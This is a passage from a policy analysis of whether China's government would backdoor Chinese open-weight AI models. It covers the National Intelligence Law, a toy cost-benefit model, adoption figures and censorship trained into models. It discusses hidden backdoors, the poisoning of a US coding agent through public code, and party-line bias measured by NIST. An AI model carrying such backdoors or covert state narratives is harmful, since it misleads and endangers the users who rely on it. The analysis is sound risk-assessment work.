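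The House chairmen use stronger language. When they opened the inquiry in April, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) said that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". That leaves open whether anyone put the vulnerabilities there on purpose. By July the concern was "growing dependence on models developed by entities subject to PRC jurisdiction", according to a letter quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

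In the foreword to their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee write that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They also warn of breaches at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Anyone who downloads a capable model can misuse it this way without a backdoor. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have seen evidence that they cannot publish. Their public case rests mostly on control and dependence. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A careful government might want that even if it thought a backdoor unlikely.

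The conclusion that Beijing *would* plant a backdoor depends on an assumption about how China's leaders weigh secrets against influence. People who argue for that conclusion usually cite the National Intelligence Law instead of defending the assumption.

### What Article 7 requires

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Anyone who obstructs their work risks up to 15 days' detention under Article 28, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

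Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security law, gave an early version of the broad reading in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). China's 2014 Counterespionage Law had required citizens and companies to help stop foreign spies. Tanner argued that the 2017 law moved their duties from defence to offence by making them help China collect its own intelligence. The law doesn't give anyone a right to refuse, define "intelligence", or explain how obstruction differs from failing to help. Legislators softened it before passage by removing "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, but they kept "organizations". Officials could also approach a company's employees as individual citizens.

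The U.S. National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) similarly warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to help Chinese intelligence services. In the Swedish policy brief *Kinas underrättelselag*, Carlsson (2025) notes that several related security laws define national security broadly and can apply outside China.

The law also has defenders. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University defended it in a Financial Times opinion piece, according to The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), which calls the law's power "insidious and pervasive". Some of its provisions support the defenders' case. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officials to exceed their powers, and Article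 27 lets anyone report them if they do.

Another limit is the purpose of the help. Article 11 describes intelligence work as gathering information about foreign-backed acts that endanger China's security and interests. China Justice Observer, a legal information site, says its purpose is to prevent, end or punish those acts. On a narrow reading, a lab might have to hand over records about a suspected foreign agent but would have no duty to sabotage its own product. But "interests" can cover almost anything, and Article 10 lets the agencies use whatever means they need, at home or abroad.

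Remler points out that Chinese companies cannot challenge such demands in an independent court. Tanner found no procedure in the law for halting an improper order, and thought a company might be able to complain only to the agency that issued it. Article 8 therefore gives a lab under pressure little protection, whatever its drafters intended.

Beijing denies using its companies in this way. In March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang told reporters that the government had not asked Chinese companies to spy on other countries and never would. When several governments restricted DeepSeek in February 2025, the foreign ministry said that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data in violation of the law. The ministry's denial does not cover anything Chinese law allows, and neither statement was about backdoors in models. Chinese industry experts responded to the House inquiry in a party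 newspaper, where they blamed American anxiety about losing technological dominance but gave no assurance about the models (Global Times, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

Even on its broadest reading, the law gives Beijing the power to compel a company's help but doesn't show that Beijing would use it. The law has applied to every Chinese manufacturer of phones, cars and routers since 2017, and nobody infers that all of their products contain backdoors. Oxford Analytica described it as partly a catch-up measure, consolidating practices and structures that other countries had built decades earlier. The law prevents a company from refusing to take part in an operation, but an intelligence service could get around a refusal anyway by secretly recruiting an engineer. Beijing would still have to weigh the value of the secrets against the damage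 a scandal would do.

The law does affect that weighing, because it makes attribution easier. If researchers found a backdoor in a Qwen model and Alibaba denied state involvement, foreigners would reply that Article 7 obliges the company to keep any such order secret. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of exposure (p) and a 50% chance of attribution (q), Beijing broke even at V = 10 and L = 200. If the law's reputation raises q to 80%, the expected loss rises from 10 to 16, which exceeds V. The same reputation may also reduce L, since customers frightened off by the law have already left. The Intelligence Law is therefore stronger evidence that Beijing could obtain a backdoor than that it would want one.

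### Who would decide

The choice could reach Beijing's leaders through the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, or through the People's Liberation Army, which runs its own intelligence service under a separate chain of command. Article 3 of the Intelligence Law puts the Central Military Commission in charge of military intelligence and a central national security leadership in charge of setting policy, coordinating the agencies and deciding major issues. Xi chairs both the military commission and the party's National Security Commission.

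*China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, finds that the law clearly divides civilian from military security work. It leaves open whether the services work together in practice. A proposal from one service might therefore reach Xi without comment from the other, let alone from the ministries responsible for industry, trade and diplomacy.

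Three ministries would bear much of the damage if a backdoor were discovered. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes Chinese AI, the Ministry of Commerce defends Chinese companies in trade disputes, and the foreign ministry would have to explain the backdoor to every government whose officials used the model. It is unclear whether they could stop the operation.

*Policy Making in China* (1988), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, is the best-known account of bargaining inside the Chinese state. It describes a system in which ministries of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. A large project moves forward when the agencies it needs negotiate an agreement, or when a leader above them settles the matter. Political scientists call this fragmented authoritarianism.

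Lieberthal and Oksenberg's model suggests that the economic ministries would not have a veto over a backdoor. They studied energy projects such as the Three Gorges Dam, which needed money, land and approvals from many parts of the state, each of which could withhold its share. A backdoor needs only a lab, or a few people inside one, and approval within the intelligence service's own chain of command. The Ministry of Commerce controls nothing the operation needs, and secrecy would keep it from objecting in time. The intelligence service can therefore harm the ministry's interests without giving it any order.

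Applying the book here is an inference, since dams are a poor guide to espionage and the book is nearly forty years old. Xi has since moved much authority from ministries to party commissions. That could help the economic side if a commission routinely considered how an operation might affect Chinese industry, or hurt it if the commission handles security and most of its members work in that field.

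The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for the related choice of whether to keep a software flaw secret for spying or tell the manufacturer. Several agencies, including the Commerce Department, help decide. China has no publicly known procedure in which officials weigh intelligence gains against industrial harm, and its Intelligence Law does not require one. The law's rules on supervision concern officials who break the law or abuse their powers. Article 25 promises compensation to organisations that lose property by helping the intelligence agencies, so the drafters knew that helping could cost them money. But compensation comes after the damage, and the article covers only those who helped, so if a backdoor at Moonshot drove customers away from Z.ai, Z.ai would have no obvious claim.

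China publishes little about how it approves intelligence operations, so the absence of a known procedure is weak evidence that none exists, and there may be an informal check. A backdoor in a champion lab's flagship model could count as one of the "major issues" that Article 3 reserves for the central leadership, particularly after Xi's public endorsement of open-source AI. An intelligence chief who took that view would ask the leadership first, but one who considered the backdoor a routine technical operation might not.

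The military has its own reason for caution, because it uses these models too. According to IANS, the House committees found a July 2026 tender for an army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. If those systems used the same weights that foreigners download, they would contain any backdoor planted in those weights, and a foreign intelligence service that discovered the trigger could try it on them. The army could insist on a copy without the backdoor, but then more people would know that the public version had one.

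### A war over Taiwan

Everything so far assumes peace. Taiwan is the core interest over which the party is most likely to fight, and Remler observes that asserting sovereignty over it requires the ability to deter or defeat American intervention. In a war with the United States over Taiwan, Beijing would care much more about learning what its enemies were doing, or making their software fail at a bad moment, than about whether American programmers liked its models the next year.

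Suppose that war raises V from 10 to 30 and cuts L from 200 to 40, since hostile countries would throw out Chinese models anyway. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. The break-even value of p × q rises from 5% to 30 / 40, or 75%. If exposure were 90% likely and attribution 80% likely, p × q would be 72% and the expected loss 28.8, slightly less than the gain of 30. With these numbers, a backdoor that would be reckless to use in peacetime is worth using in war, even if Beijing would probably be caught.

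But that calculation assumes the backdoor already exists. Beijing can't add one to weights that a foreign company has already downloaded. A self-hosted model stays the same until its user replaces it, unlike telephone network equipment, which receives software updates from its manufacturer. Beijing would therefore have to plant the backdoor before the war, when exposure would still mean a loss of 200.

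If there is a 10% chance of war while the model is still in use, a wartime value of 30 is worth only 3 when the backdoor is planted. The table's planting rows include the loss from exposure only if it happens before a war, which makes planting look slightly better than it is.

| Decision | Expected gain | Loss if exposed and attributed | Break-even p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant for peacetime spying only | 10 | 200 | 5% |
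| Plant for war only, with war 10% likely | 3 | 200 | 1.5% |
| Plant for both, with war 10% likely | 13 | 200 | 6.5% |
| Plant for war only, with war certain | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| Use an existing backdoor once war has begun | 30 | 40 | 75% |

The possibility of war adds only 1.5 percentage points to the break-even chance of exposure for a backdoor that Beijing would plant for spying anyway. Even if war were certain, the break-even for a purely wartime backdoor would be 15%, far below 75%. But outsiders have little to notice in an unused backdoor, so a planner might believe that the chance of exposure was below 1.5%.

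The table leaves out one advantage: Beijing might know the date of an attack in advance. Chinese labs release new models every few months, so if the leadership had decided to attack, it could plant a backdoor in the last release beforehand. Others would have little time to find it, and Beijing would already have written off much of the goodwill it stood to lose. This is the most worrying version of the crisis argument, because the peacetime value of 200 would no longer give Beijing a reason to hold back.

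It has practical problems. Foreigners would have to adopt the new model in the right places within a few months, while rising tension gave their governments strong reason to remove Chinese software. If they found the backdoor then, it could also warn them of an attack. And Beijing would still want neutral countries, many of which run Chinese models because they are cheap, to keep trading with China rather than join sanctions against it. If those countries could do either, a wartime L of 40 may be too low.

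It is also unclear how much disruption a backdoor in an open-weight model could cause. Airbnb's use of a Chinese model for customer support, for example, has little bearing on the defence of Taiwan. The systems most worth disrupting are more likely to run American models. Remler mentions reports that Anthropic's Claude helped American forces choose targets in Iran in 2026. A Chinese backdoor would reach the war effort mainly through suppliers, for instance in code that a contractor's programmer wrote with a Chinese model.

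Chinese intelligence might prefer to poison an American model, because a scandal would then hurt a rival's products. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine Chinese operatives doing this to a popular American coding agent by planting material in the public code it learns from. In their scenario, Chinese AI companies gain customers when the backdoor is discovered. The operation would be harder than backdooring a Chinese model, and its results less certain, because Beijing can't order an American lab to cooperate.

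Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely actors to tamper with AI models, though the risk of being identified deters them, since exposure could bring diplomatic damage and retaliation. They think states are unlikely to sabotage models (make them perform worse) while AI is not yet central to weapons or weapons development, but they expect that to change as AI becomes militarily important. They would worry most during an AI arms race between the United States and China. Such a race could begin years before any fighting, and would make a backdoor more valuable while Chinese labs were still free to publish new models.

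## What the open-source lead is worth to Beijing

The calculations so far have used an invented figure, usually 200, for what Beijing would lose if the world caught it planting a backdoor. No Chinese policy text discussed here gives a value for the open-source lead. But Chinese leaders have been writing about open source since 2017, and what they have ordered, funded or merely praised gives some idea of how much they would sacrifice for the lead.

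### From a principle in 2017 to Xi's speech in 2026

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which set out the AI goals of China's cabinet, the State Council, up to 2030, listed "Open-Source and Open" as one of four basic principles. The principle was mostly about getting Chinese companies, universities and research institutes to share their work with one another, and civilian and military users to exchange technology. Its only international element was a closing line about taking part in global AI research. The plan came out more than five years before ChatGPT, so its drafters can hardly have had today's downloadable models in mind.

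Foreigners became central to China's open-source policy in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese open models famous in January. In July the World AI Conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which appears on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The plan calls for "cross-border open-source communities" and more sharing of technical documentation. It addresses this call to "all parties", so it assigns no specific task to any Chinese official. It also asks only for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, a term it does not define.

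The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) followed in August. The cabinet sent these "AI Plus" opinions to every provincial government and ministry as an instruction. Officials are to support open-source communities, find ways to reward contributors and help develop "internationally influential open-source projects". They should also encourage universities to count open-source work towards students' course credits and lecturers' achievements. These measures are real but small, and the numerical targets are for AI devices and agents, which should reach more than 70% penetration in China by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It is much easier to tell whether an official has missed those targets than whether an open-source project has become influential enough abroad.

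A later policy, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (available in English from CSET), has the same imbalance. It aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, but the numerical target in that passage is for domestic industry, where officials are to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, released in full in March 2026, outranks all of these documents but contains little about open source. In the digital development chapters of an English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, a sentence on strengthening the open-source ecosystem ends a passage on modernising industry. Another, on open-source technology and communities for the whole world, is in a box about international cooperation. Neither has a budget or a deadline. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's general tone on AI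 "remarkably subdued". Beijing wants more soft power, but the objectives translated in *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*, by the blogger leonliao, place it under culture, next to core socialist values, in a passage that doesn't mention AI.

Xi gave the subject more prominence in July, when he urged the world to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). But China could keep all the specific promises he made even if its labs never published another model. He said that over the next five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, develop AI cooperation centres with six international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system.

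The speech still matters because Xi rarely speaks about AI in public, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds it notable that Xi reaffirmed open source amid speculation that Chinese labs would soon have to stop releasing open models. Training the best models is becoming very expensive, which makes selling access more tempting than giving the weights away, and stronger open models are riskier to release.

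### Whose money and whose idea

Most of the state help for AI companies described in these sources doesn't depend on their publishing anything. In its AI Plus opinions, the State Council asked for more government funding and "patient capital" for AI in general. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Beijing subsidises users' access to existing models and the purchase of model licences. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. A lab that kept its weights secret could benefit from cheap electricity as much as one that published them.

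The state also appears to have put little of its own money into the champion labs, and only Z.ai had state funders at the end of 2025. An exposed backdoor would therefore destroy mostly private investment.

Open release was also largely the companies' idea. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes open release as Alibaba's own strategy for building an ecosystem and infrastructure around its models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates Qwen's rise as a base for other people's models to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's breakthrough with R1. Other companies followed after R1 showed how much attention an open model could win. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models and other repositories in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold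 (Hugging Face, 2026). Moonshot had also been mostly closed before 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. The labs had already moved toward open release when the cabinet issued its instructions on open source in August 2025.

This suggests that Beijing's commitment may be shallow. A state that adopts a strategy only after it has succeeded might abandon it just as readily when something else seems more valuable. The 2017 plan doesn't prove an older commitment, because it was mainly about sharing within China. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has only adapted to its circumstances.

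But governments can come to value things they did not plan. L depends on how much Beijing would mind losing the open-source lead now, and Xi's speech suggests that it would mind more than it would have in 2024. So far, though, the state has given up very little for openness. The companies pay to train the models, and Beijing shares the credit when foreigners adopt them. The late start doesn't show that L is small, but it does mean that Beijing has no long record of making sacrifices to keep Chinese models open.

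### Which benefits need foreign trust

A backdoor scandal would barely reduce some of what Beijing gains from open models. The goal with the firmest targets is getting AI into Chinese factories, offices and homes, which doesn't depend on foreigners' trust. Free models make this cheaper, and Chinese companies would probably keep using them even after a backdoor aimed at foreigners came to light.

The same is true of much of the help that openness gives China in coping with American chip controls. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's big cloud providers. Bank of America put the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion. Labs with fewer chips benefit from sharing because they don't each have to repeat the same expensive experiments. DeepSeek,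 for example, passed on R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, some of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen. After a scandal, China would lose some of the work that foreign developers do to improve its models, but its own labs could keep learning from one another. Luong thinks that data from Chinese factories and robots may eventually give China an advantage that American labs cannot easily copy, and that advantage would depend little on foreign opinion.

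Sales of cloud services and chips are more vulnerable. Alibaba offers Qwen through its cloud platform to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The *15th Five Year Plan* includes exploring "offshore computing power infrastructure". Hugging Face notes that Chinese labs now release models with explicit support for Chinese chips.

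A backdoor would alarm some of these customers more than others. A company that rents Alibaba's servers already trusts Alibaba with its data, so a backdoor in the weights would matter less to it than to a company that self-hosts to avoid having to trust Alibaba. Low prices would also keep some customers. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had the same score on a composite of benchmarks.

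Beijing also wants more influence over global AI rules and technical standards. It is pursuing this mainly through the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which state media describe as an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). Schaefer, in the DigiChina collection, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to get developing countries to adopt Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to set up similar organisations haven't been particularly successful, and is waiting to see whether a broader range of countries will join.

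A backdoor could badly damage this effort. In the July speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that fits American restrictions on Chinese technology. Proof that China had sabotaged its own models would vindicate those restrictions. It would also make China an awkward choice to help write safety rules, though some governments might stay in WAICO for the training and cheap technology.

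Goodwill in developing countries is the benefit closest to soft power. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* quotes an analyst at the conference who took Xi's speech as a signal that China could be a reliable partner for these countries. An article by the state news agency Xinhua, republished as Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), presents Moonshot's Kimi K3 and similar models as a way to close the world's "intelligence gap". Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that such offers probably carry more weight in countries without advanced labs, which make up most of the world. A government that had accepted these models as help would have particular reason to feel betrayed if it found a backdoor in one.

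Users who lost trust in Chinese models might be able to switch to American ones. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, point out that Washington's AI plan now calls for open models as well, and they urge Washington to support them more strongly. The better the American alternatives become, the more users China would lose after a backdoor scandal.

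Counting everything Beijing hopes to gain from open-source AI would therefore overstate L. Suppose the total is worth 200, with 80 coming from faster adoption at home and from coping with chip controls. Exposure wouldn't reduce that 80. Even if China lost everything else, L would be 120, and the break-even chance of exposure and attribution for a backdoor worth 10 would rise from 5% to 8.3%. If half of the foreign benefits also survived, because many customers cared more about price than about the backdoor, L would be 60 and the break-even chance 16.7%.

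### How much the world uses Chinese models

Chinese open models lead on all three common measures of use, but the margins and the companies responsible differ. The download and derivative figures in the table come from Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 leading open language models. The traffic figures come from *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on the state-run site China.org.cn. They cover OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many models, both open and closed.

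| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Largest Chinese contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Qwen, with 82% of Chinese downloads |
| New derivative models | February 2026 | 70% | Qwen, with nearly all of them |
| Traffic on OpenRouter | 16 to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | DeepSeek, with 72% of the traffic of the six leading Chinese models |

**Downloads** are the easiest figure to find, but probably also the easiest to misread. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same model every night adds a download each night, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees may add only one. Rai reported in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million for February, or about 920 million over six months at that rate.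 Qwen's downloads may have grown quickly since then, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the two figures cover different sets of models.

Most downloads are also of very small models. Models with fewer than a billion parameters made up 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion made up 1%, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised in Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Small models are useful for jobs like search and tagging, but a defence contractor is unlikely to use one to write its software. High download figures therefore show that China has influence among developers, but not that its models run in many places worth spying on.

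**Derivative models**, which are adapted from existing models, show what developers choose to build on. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen by summer 2026, against 82,506 for Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. The count depends heavily on the definition. In March, Hugging Face put Qwen's derivatives at more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the Qwen name. A derivative may also have no users. Wallstreetcn reports that 85.6% of all models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

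But some of them matter a great deal. According to the same summary, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, though these include models that were only converted to other file formats or hardware. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) cites a South Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published from January to August. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023. Ma writes for the Global Times, a party newspaper with an interest in such findings, but the Korean press reported the study first.

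In the week to 22 November, the platform OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Six of its nine busiest models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion, or 53%, while the three American ones accounted for 19 trillion. The Chinese share may be higher, because the other 80 trillion went to models outside the top nine. The share also changes quickly. The six Chinese models' traffic fell by 6.7% from the week before, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), even though the platform's total rose.

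Token counts don't show how many people use a model, because an AI agent may call it many times to finish a single task. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that by November agents were sending 79% of the tokens on the platform, up from 19% a year earlier. Token counts don't measure revenue either. 陈 reports that in software writing, the platform's largest spending category, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of the money and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. The traffic figures also leave out models that companies run on their own servers, as Airbnb does with Qwen, even though self-hosting is the use for which Chinese labs most need credibility.

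The table also suggests that Beijing's loss would depend on which lab was disgraced. The earlier example divided an open-source lead worth 200 equally among four labs, so Beijing lost 50 if one was disgraced. But Alibaba dominates downloads and derivatives, while DeepSeek dominates OpenRouter. If Alibaba accounts for 70% of the lead's value, Beijing could lose 140 over a backdoor in Qwen, even if no suspicion spread to other labs. The break-even chance of exposure for a backdoor worth 10 would then be about 7%, down from 20% with an equal split. A planner who cared about the open-source lead would have the most reason to keep backdoors out of Qwen, and much less reason to keep them out of Kimi or Z.ai's GLM.

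### Governments as users

Governments make up a small part of these totals, but they matter disproportionately to Beijing because they vote in international bodies and decide which suppliers their ministries may use. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a 2025 version of its Sea-Lion model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen. Malaysia made an announcement about DeepSeek but quickly withdrew it, which was less encouraging for Beijing.

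Countries can use Chinese models without siding with China. Hugging Face explains that open weights appeal to governments because they can adapt a model to local data, run it on domestic hardware and rely less on foreign cloud companies. A government with those motives wants independence from every foreign supplier, including China. South Korea, for example, has chosen five national champions, including LG's AI lab, to build competitive models, while its developers also build on Qwen.

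South Korea is also a reason to doubt that adoption produces much goodwill. Pew Research Center surveys have found for years that most South Koreans view China unfavourably, yet Chinese models still became the most common basis for new Korean ones. Adoption may still have affected the views of the developers themselves, who are few and might otherwise have liked China even less. A survey comparing the views of similar people before and after they started using Chinese models would be better evidence than any download count. If adoption does little for China's image, a scandal would destroy less goodwill, and Beijing would mainly lose foreign sales and standing with other governments.

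## Where Beijing has put control ahead of trust abroad

Beijing can easily praise open source, so its choices when foreigners' trust conflicts with another of its aims are better evidence of how much it values that trust. Two of its AI policies have created such a conflict. Chinese censorship rules lead models to repeat party positions to users around the world, and since mid-2026 officials have been preparing limits on which models foreigners can get.

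### Censorship in the weights

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require output to "uphold core socialist values" and forbid anything that incites "the overturn of the socialist system" or harms the nation's image, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* explains. To enforce such rules, Remler writes, the state requires developers to submit documents to a registry run by the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment before launching a public AI product. Technical standards turn the political requirements into specific tests, and the authorities have the right to access training data and model parameters.

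Some of the resulting censorship applies only on the labs' own services. In DeepSeek's chat window, R1 would sometimes write its reasoning about a forbidden subject, then delete everything and decline to answer. People who ran the model themselves avoided much of this, but they still got whatever political training was in the weights.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran downloaded models itself to measure how much they repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. It asked them 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated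 four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. A model's score is the average percentage of party talking points that its answers agree with. The newest of the three DeepSeek models, V3.1, scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

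NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, used a larger set of questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In Chinese, the answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points, roughly the same as those from DeepSeek's R1-0528, a May 2025 update to R1. Kimi scored 7% in English, and its answers in Spanish and Arabic showed very little censorship.

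CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the DeepSeek report to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But academic work supports the same conclusion. According to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, a 2026 paper in the journal PNAS Nexus tested nine models on 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time, and the Western ones at most 3%.

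Researchers at the University of Southern California, interviewed by ChinaFile, asked R1 more than 600 sensitive questions, and it left fewer than 2% unanswered. More often it gave a response that sounded like propaganda or avoided the question. Refusals are easy to notice, but a foreign user who knows little about China could easily miss propaganda or evasion.

The timing of R1-0528 is evidence against the view that Beijing puts foreign trust first. DeepSeek released this update four months after R1 had won it a large foreign audience, which it then risked losing. China Media Project (2025), an independent research group, found that earlier versions of R1 had tried to match the depth of ChatGPT's answers on some sensitive questions, while the update was "unabashedly compliant" with the party line. Closer attention from the Chinese authorities may explain the change, but no one outside DeepSeek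 has shown that it does.

Remler goes further and writes that each new model aligns more closely with the party's ideology. CAISI's results don't fit this claim well. In December 2025, it still called DeepSeek's R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, although it had also tested the newer V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, its next evaluation of the company, published in May 2026, covers only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether censorship has increased since.

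It is also unclear how much the rules were meant to affect foreigners. The scores are highest in Chinese, which suggests that the rules mainly target what Chinese citizens read. Foreigners then get a milder slant because the labs publish one set of weights for everyone. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, however, connects the models' slant to the party's official policy of guiding public opinion, and warns that Europeans could meet Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model. If Beijing welcomes that, it may see censored exports as a gain rather than a sacrifice of trust.

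The Swedish agency found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove this guidance, but the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it said was free of censorship and pro-Beijing bias. Another model was distilled from the DeepSeek model that denied the Uyghur camps, meaning that it learned from that model's answers. Albergotti reports that this distilled model acknowledged evidence that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". ChinaFile found no clear sign that the Chinese government minds how easily foreigners can undo its censorship, which again suggests that foreigners are not the main target.

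The Chinese state required labs to censor their models, the labs trained the models to comply, and those models ended up on foreign companies' own servers. A backdoor ordered by the state could reach those companies the same way. But the censorship requirement is published and applies to every lab, and thousands of employees can discuss it. A backdoor order would have to go to a few people who kept it secret, so the labs' compliance with the censorship rules is only weak evidence of how easily the state could arrange a backdoor.

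### What censorship has cost

Censorship has done little to slow the spread of Chinese models. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023, Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT. DeepSeek's success overturned such expectations, according to ChinaFile. By NIST's count, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Carl Franzen, executive editor of VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that companies use AI for questions like "Where is my order?" and rarely need to ask about Taiwan or Tiananmen. On Reddit, enthusiasts mocked people who kept testing DeepSeek with political questions.

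Beijing has not had to choose between censoring its labs' models and having them adopted abroad. It accepts a small loss of goodwill for censorship, which it considers essential to its rule, but it might still refuse a large loss to get a few more secrets through backdoors.

Foreigners have reacted much more strongly to threats to their own data. Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan restricted DeepSeek on government devices because of data security, and Germany asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores there. Customers, too, would run a censored model from China but would not send their data there. An executive at Z.ai said that a Chinese company has to release open models to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", according to Cheung and Wang. (An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers.)

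A backdoor is much closer to data theft than to censorship, because it would harm the companies and ministries that use the model, even those that never ask it about politics. The mild reaction to censorship is therefore a poor guide to L, Beijing's loss from a proven backdoor, and the bans on DeepSeek's app are a better one.

Censorship may yet drive away more foreign customers. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago told ChinaFile that political training could make a model less reliable on non-political subjects. If Hirundo was right that it also weakens the code Qwen writes for disfavoured customers, ordinary business users have a reason to care about it. Beijing would then face a harder choice over whether to let labs drop the political training from the versions they release abroad. Allowing it would give outsiders good evidence that Beijing is willing to give up some control for foreign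 trust. If Beijing refused while customers were leaving, the argument that it would protect its labs' credibility would be considerably weaker.

### Keeping the best models at home

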